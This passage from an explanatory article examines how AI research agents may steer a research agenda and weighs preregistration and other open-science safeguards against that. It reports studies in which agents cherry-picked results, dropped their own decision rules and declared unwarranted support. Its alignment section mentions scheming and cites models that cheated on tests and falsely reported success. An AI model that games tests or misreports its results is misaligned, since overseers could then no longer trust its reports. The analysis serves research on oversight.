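# Open-science safeguards against AI agents capturing a research agenda

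## What it means for AI agents to capture a research agenda

A research agenda is the set of questions that a group works on, the order in which it takes them up, and the share of money, computing power and time that each one gets. Many people shape it. A government decides how much goes to cancer and how much to astronomy, a funding agency calls for proposals on early detection, the head of a laboratory puts three people on blood markers, and a doctoral student decides which samples to run first. Most of these people set directions, which are broad aims that fit in a sentence or two and leave room for many specific questions. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) propose that public institutions and affected communities keep authority over the goals and uses of research, and that researchers keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation.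 They acknowledge that the line between the two is blurry, since a choice of method can carry a value judgement, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Research agents now make some of these choices. A research agent is a language model with tools (web search, a programming environment, sometimes laboratory equipment) that carries out several steps of a study, from question to write-up, with little human input. FARS, a system that Tang, Hu and colleagues described in June 2026, produced 166 complete papers on 67 machine learning topics during its first public deployment. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a smaller example, run on one laptop. Fujimura gave an ordinary coding agent a long instruction document and let it pick its own question in each of five runs. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions across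 the runs and took roughly 30 to 75 minutes to settle on one each time. It then did the study, wrote the paper and revised it after a model from another developer had rerun the analysis. Nobody gave it research advice along the way.

Companies use agents on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That small share is weak evidence about who picks the experiments, because a ranked list of ten experiments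 takes a few hundred words and the code for one of them takes thousands.

AI agents can produce so many studies that people can read only a small fraction of them. Somebody or something must then decide which ones people read.

### Capture, fraud, error and delegation

Agenda capture is a state in which AI agents' proposals, selections and framings determine what a group studies next, while people still formally decide. If the group would have worked on a different question had the agents ranked it first, and this holds month after month, then the agents are setting the agenda, even though people hold the meetings and sign the budget. Capture is hard to prove and easy to deny because an approval looks the same from outside whether the person weighed the question or accepted it without much thought.

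Capture differs from fraud in that it requires neither deception nor a false statement. Every study in a captured agenda can be sound, so a group that catches all its errors may still have lost control of what it works on. Capture also differs from open delegation, because nobody decides to hand anything over. In an example of open delegation, Fujimura decided in advance to leave the question to the agent, said so in public and reported every run of the frozen system. A reader can therefore see exactly what Fujimura handed over and can object to it.

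One could also call it capture when laboratory heads approve trusted junior colleagues' ideas without much thought, as they always have, but AI agents differ from those colleagues in two ways. Colleagues can be questioned about their judgement and answer for it to the community, and current AI systems cannot, a point Heidari and Mohseni make in response to a related worry. In practice, eight junior researchers also bring different training and biases to a laboratory, whereas eight copies of one model share the same ones.

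The harder objection is that the agents might choose research questions better than people do. Funders and scientists already pick most questions with little input from the people the research affects, so it is not obvious why their privilege should be defended. Heidari and Mohseni grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI could know human values perfectly. They reply that even a perfect forecast of an election would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This argument is good for national priorities but much weaker for the order of next week's experiments, and they accept this, since they allow people to delegate routine choices. They ask people to set the standards for judging proposals, to adopt a proposal only for reasons they can state, and to keep real power to refuse.

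Researchers can lose that power by not using it. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes how researchers who hand questions to an AI lose their overview of a field and their sense of how hard or useful a question is. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned of a "flattening of the difficulty profile". When every question takes one prompt, the few far-reaching ones no longer stand out.

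### Five points where direction can pass to agents

Agents can first capture a research agenda when they propose questions. People who choose from a list don't see what it leaves out, and what agents put on it can depend on accidents. At one stage in developing the system, Fujimura told the agent only to work in computer science, under tight limits on storage and running time. Seven of its fifteen candidate questions then concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data. The agent had apparently drawn its topics from its own working conditions. When Fujimura dropped the field and added a sentence that suggested societal problems and open data, fourteen of fifteen candidates concerned societal problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the results suggest that whoever writes two sentences of a prompt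 may control more of an agenda than anyone in the group realises.

The next choice is which runs to pursue. A run is one execution of an experiment or analysis, whether or not anyone reports it. Agents start many short trials and continue those that look promising. In one of Fujimura's runs, the second-highest-scoring candidate was the question of whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it could not get access to the model it needed. This was sensible under the agent's rules, but a person might have written to the model's owners to ask for access.

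Agents then choose which results to report. Like people, they can p-hack, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result, and researchers can measure how often they do. Selective reporting shifts an agenda even when it isn't p-hacking, because a result left in a log file doesn't prompt follow-up studies. In Fujimura's study of how to map small wetlands, the draft abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had come out differently. The reviewing model had access to the complete records and caught this.

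The wording of a conclusion matters separately from the numbers. Another draft in the same series reported that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. Scrambled versions of the data had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying the claim in such a case, but didn't follow it in the abstract. After review, the agent used the same runs to conclude that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established". A funder would probably pay for a bigger study after reading the draft, but probably not after reading the revision.

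The agents' last choice is what to list as "next steps" at the end of a report. A person with thirty reports and one afternoon to plan next month's budget will read that list more closely than the methods. The list also depends on the agents' earlier choices about which questions to propose, which runs to keep, which results to report, and how to describe them.

### Three months in an invented laboratory

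A hypothetical group of six people studies why street trees die young. They have agreed that two thirds of the work should go to soil and roots and one third to the leaf canopy. Soil data come from a few sensors in the ground and have gaps, while canopy data come free from satellites. The group funds twelve agent-run projects a month. When the agents propose follow-ups, the group approves the same fraction of soil proposals as of canopy proposals.

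Two small regularities cause the damage. After pilot runs, the agents stop half of the soil projects because the readings are too noisy, but none of the canopy projects. Soil reports also end with two next steps, while canopy reports end with four because richer data allow more analyses.

| Month | Funded: soil / canopy | Finished: soil / canopy | Next steps: soil / canopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 16 |
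| 2 | 4 / 8 | 2 / 8 | 4 / 32 |
| 3 | 1 / 11 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 44 |

In the second month the group approves half of each pile, and in the third month a third of each, rounded to whole projects. The one soil project left in the third month happens to fail its pilot. The fourth month's list has 44 proposals, none of them about roots. The head of the laboratory uses the agents' summaries to write a grant renewal, which describes a group that monitors canopies from space.

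Nobody voted for that, and no report contained an error. It happened because every cycle multiplies the ratio of soil to canopy projects by *r* = (*a* × *f*) / (*b* × *g*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of soil and canopy projects that survive the pilot, and *f* and *g* are the numbers of next steps that each finished soil or canopy report yields. Here *r* is (½ × 2) / (1 × 4), or one quarter. Any value below one sends the soil share towards zero, but values closer to one take longer. With *r* at 0.9, the starting ratio of two to one becomes one to two after a little over thirteen months. The calculation also leaves out how the members report and word their results. Including this would make them less even-handed than they are in the story, because canopy findings look cleaner on the page.

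Unlike the group in this example, a real group has members who can propose their own questions, and anyone who counted the soil projects in the second month could have restored the balance at the next meeting. The drift happens only if a group takes all its proposals from the agents' list and never compares its projects as a whole with what it set out to do. When agents generate proposals at machine volume, the group becomes more likely to rely entirely on their list, and finding out why each soil project stopped becomes impossible.

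### Evidence that topics narrow

Research topics can narrow even when people make all the choices. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that use AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. They then represented papers as points in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, sampled batches of AI and non-AI papers, and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The typical AI batch covered a region 4.63% narrower than the typical non-AI batch, and the contraction appeared in more than 70% of over two hundred sub-fields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many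 papers as those who did not and received nearly five times the citations. Each of them had good reason to choose topics with plentiful data, where the tools worked.

The most common methods in those papers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which are statistical tools that do not propose research, so the finding should not be read as a measurement of agents. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, and they call their analysis of the years since large language models arrived preliminary. The 4.63% is a gap between two groups of papers, not a decline over time, although the abstract's statement that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics could be read that way. Hao and colleagues also do not claim to have fully established cause. A scientist may adopt AI because their topic already has abundant data.

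At least one case points the other way. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examined what biologists did once they had predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, which fits Hao and colleagues' explanation rather well. On their account, the amount of available data steers researchers, so a tool that fills a gap can broaden a field.

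In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) ran five agent designs with each of five language models. They gave the agents sets of five published papers and prompted them for novel ideas, in one design for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Across 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, the average distance between ideas in the same area, a measure of breadth, was 0.554, which is 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models that was not a small open model. The agents' ideas also touched on 28.5% of the keywords that dominated each field in the following year, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same starting literature.

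Part of the difference in breadth may come from the test's design. Agents drew each idea from five papers, and ideas that combine several papers tend to vary less than the papers themselves. The agents could also search for other literature, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The models tested are also no longer the strongest. Still, Fujimura saw something similar with a much newer model that was assigned no papers. The agent listed the same satellite dataset, AlphaEarth, among its starting technologies in all five runs and used it in four of the five studies, although the runs had no access to one another. However, the instructions required recent technology with public outputs, and few technologies qualify. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as technology push, in which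 researchers start from a capable tool and look for problems that suit it.

### Why alignment research is a hard case

In most sciences, a badly chosen research direction wastes money, and somebody eventually notices. In alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, that correction may not come in time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines the plan to let agents do a growing share of this work, with each generation of agents helping to establish that the next one is safe. It argues that the plan could leave people confident in a dangerous system even if the agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

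Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus, are still easy to judge, but for others human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment has many of the latter because nobody can safely release a powerful system and wait to see whether it does harm. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions as hard-to-supervise tasks, which means that people are bad at checking the decisions they lose when a research agenda is captured.

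Errors get through even without sabotage. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Ten papers may each suggest that a new system is safe while relying on the same unstated assumption, and a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Agents may come to design the measures everyone uses to judge progress, and a flaw in a measure then affects every later study that tries to score well on it. A group that cannot read everything might ask an agent to pick out the key papers, but its confidence then depends on the agent's judgment of which papers matter.

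Bowkis and colleagues outline two stages of this automation. Early on, people set the targets and directions, and agents optimise and test. Later, agents invent research paradigms and measures and propose directions within them, while people evaluate outputs and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. People still make the formal decisions at that stage, but their control over the agenda depends on having a source of ideas and a standard of judgement that did not come from the agents.

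The paper is an argument, and its evidence from existing systems concerns cruder failures. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their reasoning also implies that human control does not guarantee good research directions, since people may judge them badly in this field. Human control does keep the choice with someone who can answer for it, and it keeps a check on the agents that the agents did not write. Bowkis and colleagues look mainly to better training and supervision methods to make agents perform the fuzzy tasks reliably.

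### Four safeguards and two tests

Open science practices make the process of research public along with its results. Four of them, some in altered form, might keep the choice of research direction with people. In preregistration by humans, people publish a time-stamped statement of the question, the analysis or both before anyone knows the results. In disclosure of every run, a group publishes a record of each experiment and analysis its agents executed, including those they abandoned. In replication by differently trained models, agents from another model family test a claim with new data, new code or both. Another model family means models from another developer with largely different training data and methods, though ideas from different models can still resemble one another. In rotation, people write down a set of research directions and move the agents' effort among them on a schedule.

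Two tests apply to all four safeguards. One is whether the safeguard keeps the choice of research direction with people. Open-science practices developed largely to protect the accuracy of results, but the street-tree laboratory's results were already accurate, so checking its reports for accuracy would not have stopped the drift.

A safeguard may also require more human time as agents produce more research. People have a limited number of hours each month for choosing, reading and checking research, their human attention budget. A check that takes one hour per study takes ten hours when agents produce ten studies and a thousand hours when they produce a thousand. A decision that people make once per research direction takes the same time in either case. When a check needs more hours than people have, they skip it, apply it to a sample or give it to another agent. A safeguard meant to hold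 the agents to a human choice can then become another approval that nobody has thought about.

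## Preregistering the analysis

Researchers who have seen their data can p-hack without meaning to. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a 2011 simulation in which researchers could vary five ordinary choices, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to collect more observations. Where no effect existed, they would find a statistically significant one more than 60% of the time, instead of the 5% expected by chance. Preregistering the analysis settles such choices in advance.

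### What a plan fixes

Suppose the street-tree laboratory wants to know whether compacted soil kills young trees. Its plan would have five parts.

| Part of the plan | Example | What the group could otherwise do after seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every tree the city planted in 2019 and 2020 | Add or drop a year |
| Exclusions | Trees that a vehicle hit; sensors with over 20% of readings missing | Drop the sensors that spoil the pattern |
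| Outcome | Death within five years of planting | Switch to leaf loss or trunk growth |
| Model | A regression of death on soil density, adjusting for species and traffic | Try other adjustments until one works |
| Decision rule | Support if trees in denser soil die more often and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero; otherwise no support | Describe a weak or mixed result as support |

The decision rule specifies in advance which results would count for or against the hypothesis. People forget it more easily than the other parts of a preregistration because it seems too obvious to write down.

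Researchers ordinarily write the plan for their own study and upload it to a registry, such as the Open Science Framework or, for medical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov. The registry dates the plan and keeps that version, usually without anyone reviewing it. When agents run the study, one can draft the plan and a script can file it within a minute, so the time stamp no longer shows that a person thought about the plan. Preregistration by humans requires a person to decide what the plan says and sign it.

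To check the paper, a reader finds the plan, confirms that its date precedes the data, and compares it with the paper item by item. Where they differ, the reader checks whether the text, notes or supplement disclose the change. Departures can be harmless or even wise. One team of psychologists planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and reported it. Unreported departures are a problem because readers then mistake an improvised analysis for a planned one.

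### The record with human scientists

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

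Because the split is perfect, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute took a larger part in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot show causation. Their list of trials also shows that 18 of the later 25 were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many were probably registered while already running. The paper's more persuasive, though less famous, finding is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Nearly half could therefore have announced a success if the investigators had been free to pick their outcome afterwards.

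A plan restrains authors only if they follow it or disclose where they did not, and many do neither. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined articles that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because the final version was unclear or basic details were missing. For the other 27, they compared the planned hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusions, procedure and analysis with the published study. Two studies matched their plans throughout, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusions (12).

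These were early adopters, and some of the departures were trivial. But van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues later compared plans and papers for 300 psychology studies and again found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed departures were frequent. Discrepancies are also common in medicine, which has been registering studies for much longer. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies changed a primary outcome and between 50% and 75% changed a secondary one. These figures include some disclosed changes, because many of the articles did not record whether changes had been disclosed. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a more recent study of gastroenterology and hepatology journals, found major changes in 76 of 285 trials,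 or 27%.

Few deviations from a preregistered plan get caught, partly because checking for them is tedious. Claesen and colleagues describe authors who wrote "racial prejudice" in the plan and "racial bias" in the paper, or who planned a regression without saying which terms it would contain. When one group of journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, the rate of discrepancies did not fall. Agents may make checking easier, since they work in code and a second program can compare that code with the plan line by line.

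### Forty runs of one study

Seventy-three teams of social scientists used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) later gave the task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did the whole study 20 times, without human help or memory of earlier runs. In every run it wrote a plan, then the code, then a conclusion.

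The agents planned more analyses than the human teams did. Alizadeh and colleagues counted the analyses each plan implied by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of ways of measuring immigration. They compared the agents with 20 of the 73 human teams, chosen at random. The human plans implied 9.8 analyses on average, and the teams ran 1.8 times as many. Claude Code planned 20.3 on average and ran 2.6 times as many, exceeding its plan in every run. Codex planned 18.6 and ran about as many on average, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 58. A long and careful plan from an agent is therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

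Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the 20 runs under two other prompts. In one, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This changed many of the agents' methodological choices but had no detectable effect on their average estimates, and the small changes in their verdicts could be due to chance. In the other prompt, which the researchers call confirmatory, they told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

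| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses planned, on average | 9.8 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Analyses executed, relative to plan | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | about 1.0 times |
| Estimates significantly negative, neutral prompt | 22.1% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Estimates significantly negative, confirmatory prompt | – | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Verdict of support, neutral prompt | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
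| Verdict of support, confirmatory prompt | – | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

A negative estimate favours the hypothesis. Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code's share of negative estimates rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, but the share of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. Anyone who looked only at the distribution of estimates would have concluded that the prompt had almost no effect.

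The change was in how Claude Code drew conclusions from its estimates. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit decision rule, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant, compared with 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift in verdicts to the missing rules. Of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, at least 10 ended in a verdict of support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without one.

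Omitting the rule can't be the whole explanation, however. The agent declared support in 18 confirmatory runs, but only 12 confirmatory runs lacked a rule, so it must have declared support in at least 6 of the 8 that had one. The rules had become easier to satisfy, since demanding ones of the four-in-six kind fell from six plans to two. The agent also quoted the plan's rule less often, in only two confirmatory conclusions compared with ten neutral ones. Codex's verdicts, by contrast, hardly moved, even though none of its neutral plans had a section setting out a decision rule.

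A rule that an agent writes for itself, and can ignore when it writes up, is thus weak protection. The agent in Fujimura's wetlands study did this unprompted when it left its own rule out of the abstract. The decision rule is still the part of the plan most worth fixing in advance, provided that a person writes it and a short script applies it to the estimates. A plan that fixed everything else would have constrained Claude Code's estimates, which were already steady, but not its verdicts. With about a quarter of its estimates significantly negative, the average confirmatory run would probably have fallen well short of four in six. The rule takes only a sentence or two to write, and one rule can often serve every study in a research direction.

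This is an inference from the results, since Alizadeh and colleagues did not test a rule imposed from outside. They also studied a single question, and only one of the two agents gave way. Claude Code was arguably following instructions, since somebody had asked for supporting results, but a reader of the 18 reports would not know about the request.

### Which estimates the rule applies to

A decision rule does little good if an agent can choose which number to feed into it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyse the same kind of survey data on immigration, along with data on coffee, social media and gut bacteria. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one of the hundred models as its answer. The agents differed only in a short paragraph that gave them a belief about the question.

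On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs ended up 0.020 apart in their average estimates, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The two groups were almost identical in the first round, diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a final model. One agent took a negative association as evidence for its view. Another saw practically the same association, suspected that differences between countries were distorting it, and added adjustments. Either response is defensible, and 86% of all the reports passed a methodological review by another AI system.

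Alizadeh and colleagues found no such effect of belief. This may be because they averaged over everything an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues made the agent search in rounds and commit to one result. The two studies also used different models. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports results closer to those of Alizadeh and colleagues. In about 5,000 runs on three datasets, telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, while telling them to look for confirmation had a large one. The share of runs that declared support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones.

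Bertran and colleagues fixed the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and conclusions still varied widely. Miao and colleagues also fixed the quantity in one version of their experiment, and a similar gap between opposing agents remained. The gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times the gap among human researchers, and far wider than the gap in the estimates. This matters because most decision rules depend on significance. The laboratory therefore has to specify which model its rule about dense soil applies to, or how to combine the results of several models.

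Nobody can list every analytic choice in advance. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from the agents' runs in Bertran and colleagues' study were not on the study's fixed list. At least one of these unlisted choices changed a conclusion. As a partial remedy, Bertran and colleagues suggest giving a published plan to many agents and seeing where their analyses diverge. A research group could do this before filing its plan, using data with scrambled outcomes, to find gaps in the plan without learning the results.

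### When the data already exist

A time stamp shows that the plan existed before the paper, but not that it existed before the analysis. Even in medicine, where recruiting patients takes months and leaves records, *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 92 of 559 published trials (16.5%) were registered only after they were complete.

An agent working on an existing dataset makes it far easier to register a plan after seeing the results. Each analysis in Miao and colleagues' study, with its hundred models, took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. An agent, or the person directing it, can run the study in the morning, register the version that worked, and run it again in the afternoon. The resulting paper will match its plan, so it will do better than most honest papers on a check like that of Claesen and colleagues. If the agent explored the data before drafting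 the plan, the person who signs it may not know that it did.

Preregistration traditionally works because the data do not exist yet. Many studies now use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts, and anyone can query a released model repeatedly until some wording of the prompt gives the desired result. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) address this problem by committing to a model that nobody can query yet.

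Under their protocol, researchers first develop the whole procedure on current models. They then register the exact prompts, the settings, the statistical test, how they will treat unusable answers, and the criteria for which future models are eligible. These criteria must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. The researchers then run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after registration.

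To test how well this works, Thomas and colleagues built two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or not. The true share of AI-written reviews is presumably zero, because the public had no capable language models at the time. In the other, models read pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on models from four developers. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time. The mitigation rate is the share of these hacks that fail on the next model released.

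The rate was 17 of 23 (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the new one. When they simulated a researcher who deliberately registers the most promising hack, the rate stayed at 60% or more. It was at least 50% when they allowed models from only one developer, though some of those samples were tiny. Real effects that they had added to the diary data survived the change of model about as well as a repeat with the same model.

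The diary result is weak evidence that a prompt that really biases one model will fail to bias the next. A fair coin comes up heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. A model that merely guessed would therefore often count as hacked, and the hack would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% that the protocol achieved. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance in an ordinary test. Blocking lucky results is still useful, since much p-hacking exploits luck. The review task avoids this problem, but the newest models rarely mistook a human review for an AI one under any configuration, so some hacks may have failed simply because models got better at the task.

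Waiting for better models does not replace committing to an analysis in advance, though. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, and a researcher who had not committed could have looked for it. The wait for a new model is also short, with a median of 10.3 days over the period studied.

The protocol's main limit is that it covers only studies in which a language model produces the data. It does not help when an agent analyses an existing survey, because a new model would read the same file. The closest equivalent for such analyses is data that nobody has seen, such as the survey's next wave or a portion that its custodian has withheld.

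### Experiments on agents

Language models can also be the subjects of an experiment. Researchers test whether they lie, cooperate or share human biases, and a good deal of alignment research takes this form. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 choices that such experiments leave open. Some are familiar from psychology, such as which outliers to remove. Many have no counterpart in a study of people:

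- **The model:** its family and version, the randomness of its answers, how much computation it may use, and whether it has had extra training.
- **Its surroundings:** memory, tools, standing instructions, the number of agents and their roles, and the timing of requests.
- **The prompt:** wording, worked examples, length, retrieved documents, and the order of instructions.
- **The answers:** how to code them, what to do with refusals, what counts as valid, and when to ask again.

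These choices combine into many possible analyses. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, five questions and other variations. Some combinations showed reverse anchoring, some showed none, and others showed effects well above the typical human range. The spread somewhat overstates the problem, because there can be real differences in bias between models or questions. But a researcher could easily have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

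In a template for such studies, Vaccaro asks researchers for exact model versions, verbatim prompts, a decision rule, and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro also asks how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, to address the problem of people exploring first and registering later. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that lying on the record is riskier for them than not mentioning the exploration. This works less well when an agent did the exploring, because a person can sign a false statement in good faith. The statement is therefore worth little unless the agent's logs support it.

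Vaccaro argues that the low cost of running an experiment is the reason to register it, since expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. This is a reply to some economists who have argued that registration is hardly worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Sharing the code for the version that worked doesn't solve the problem, because others can repeat that version but still can't see what else was tried.

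### Choosing what to register

Maziarz raises an objection that would hold even if every plan were complete and every author followed it. Results in many fields depend on small design decisions, and journals favour results that differ from published ones. Researchers who know their field can guess which design will give a novel result and register that one, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". A drug company, for example, can register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. Each study is honest by the usual standard, but researchers across the field are collectively trying one analysis after another and publishing what comes out.

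Maziarz acknowledges that strict definitions of p-hacking would exclude this, since no single team misuses its data. Studying a question in different ways can also be good science, because it shows when a result depends on the method. The practice becomes harmful when results are selected, and agents make selection easy. If 20 teams test an effect that doesn't exist, one of them should get a significant result by chance. A single laboratory with agents could register 200 variants in a week and expect ten such results, each with a plan that the agent had followed exactly.

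A public registry helps by revealing the other 190, if somebody counts them. AsPredicted, a registry popular in psychology, blocks near-duplicate entries, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. Maziarz doubts that counting is enough, because different designs give different answers for reasons other than chance, so nobody can say how many positive results to expect. That seems right for a whole field, but the head of a laboratory has an easier task and can at least ask how many versions the agents registered before the one under review.

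### Whose question it was

Pre-hacking happens before an analysis plan exists, when someone decides which study is worth registering. Agents can capture an agenda at the same stage, and an analysis plan doesn't stop them. Even if the street-tree laboratory had registered a flawless plan for every project, its work would still have shifted from roots to canopies.

Preregistration interrupts the drift at the point where results are interpreted. If a person writes the decision rule and a script applies it, an agent can't attract follow-up money by turning weak estimates into "support". But the agents may still have chosen the question. To protect that choice too, people would have to record the question before the agents propose one. A form that asks only for data, exclusions, outcome, model and decision rule also has no space for why anyone wanted the answer.

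## Preregistering the question

A person can put their name to a research question by writing it, picking it from an agent's list, or approving the only one the agent offers. All three produce a dated registry entry with a human signature, so any of them can pass as preregistration by humans, but they give the person very different amounts of choice.

### Writing, picking and approving

Suppose the head of the street-tree laboratory writes down the question "Do young trees lose roots before their leaves show damage?" before any agent has proposed anything. The head has then decided what the group wants to know and, at least roughly, what it can do without knowing. An agent may still make the wording more precise or point out that somebody answered the question years ago.

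Someone who picks from a list can compare the proposals and turn down dull or unworkable ones. But they won't notice that the root question is missing unless they already had it in mind. Someone who approves a single proposal has only a veto, which gives them no way to start a good project.

People often write a question soon after asking a chatbot what is interesting in their field. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme. Scientists developing a specific question typically supplied it, or the idea behind it, and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. When exploring research directions, they often asked the AI what to investigate. According to a Chinese press report on the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), scientists supplied a specific question in about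 35% of messages about ideas, asked for improvements to an existing idea in 36%, and asked the AI for research questions in 23%.

Most of these scientists were therefore bringing their own questions. But they asked the model for research directions, which is worrying because that is the broad choice Heidari and Mohseni would most like people to keep. A registry that recorded only the final question would credit it to the scientist, even if the model had suggested the direction. However, these are counts of requests, and a scientist who asks for ten directions may use none of them.

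### The advantage of making the proposal

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed what happens when one party makes a proposal and another can only accept or reject it. In their model, an official proposes a public budget to voters, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that everyone knows in advance. An official who wants a larger budget than the voters do can often get one, because the voters compare it with the fallback rather than with the budget they would have chosen.

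The same reasoning applies to a laboratory and its agent. Suppose research directions lie on a line, with work done entirely by instruments in the ground at 0 and work that relies more and more on satellites further along. The laboratory is at 0, the person in charge would like it at 6, and the agent's proposals tend towards 10. The person prefers whichever option is nearer to 6. When the agent proposes 10, the person accepts, because 10 is four steps from 6 and 0 is six steps away. The decision is sensible and improves on the status quo, but it also puts the laboratory exactly where the agent's proposals were heading.

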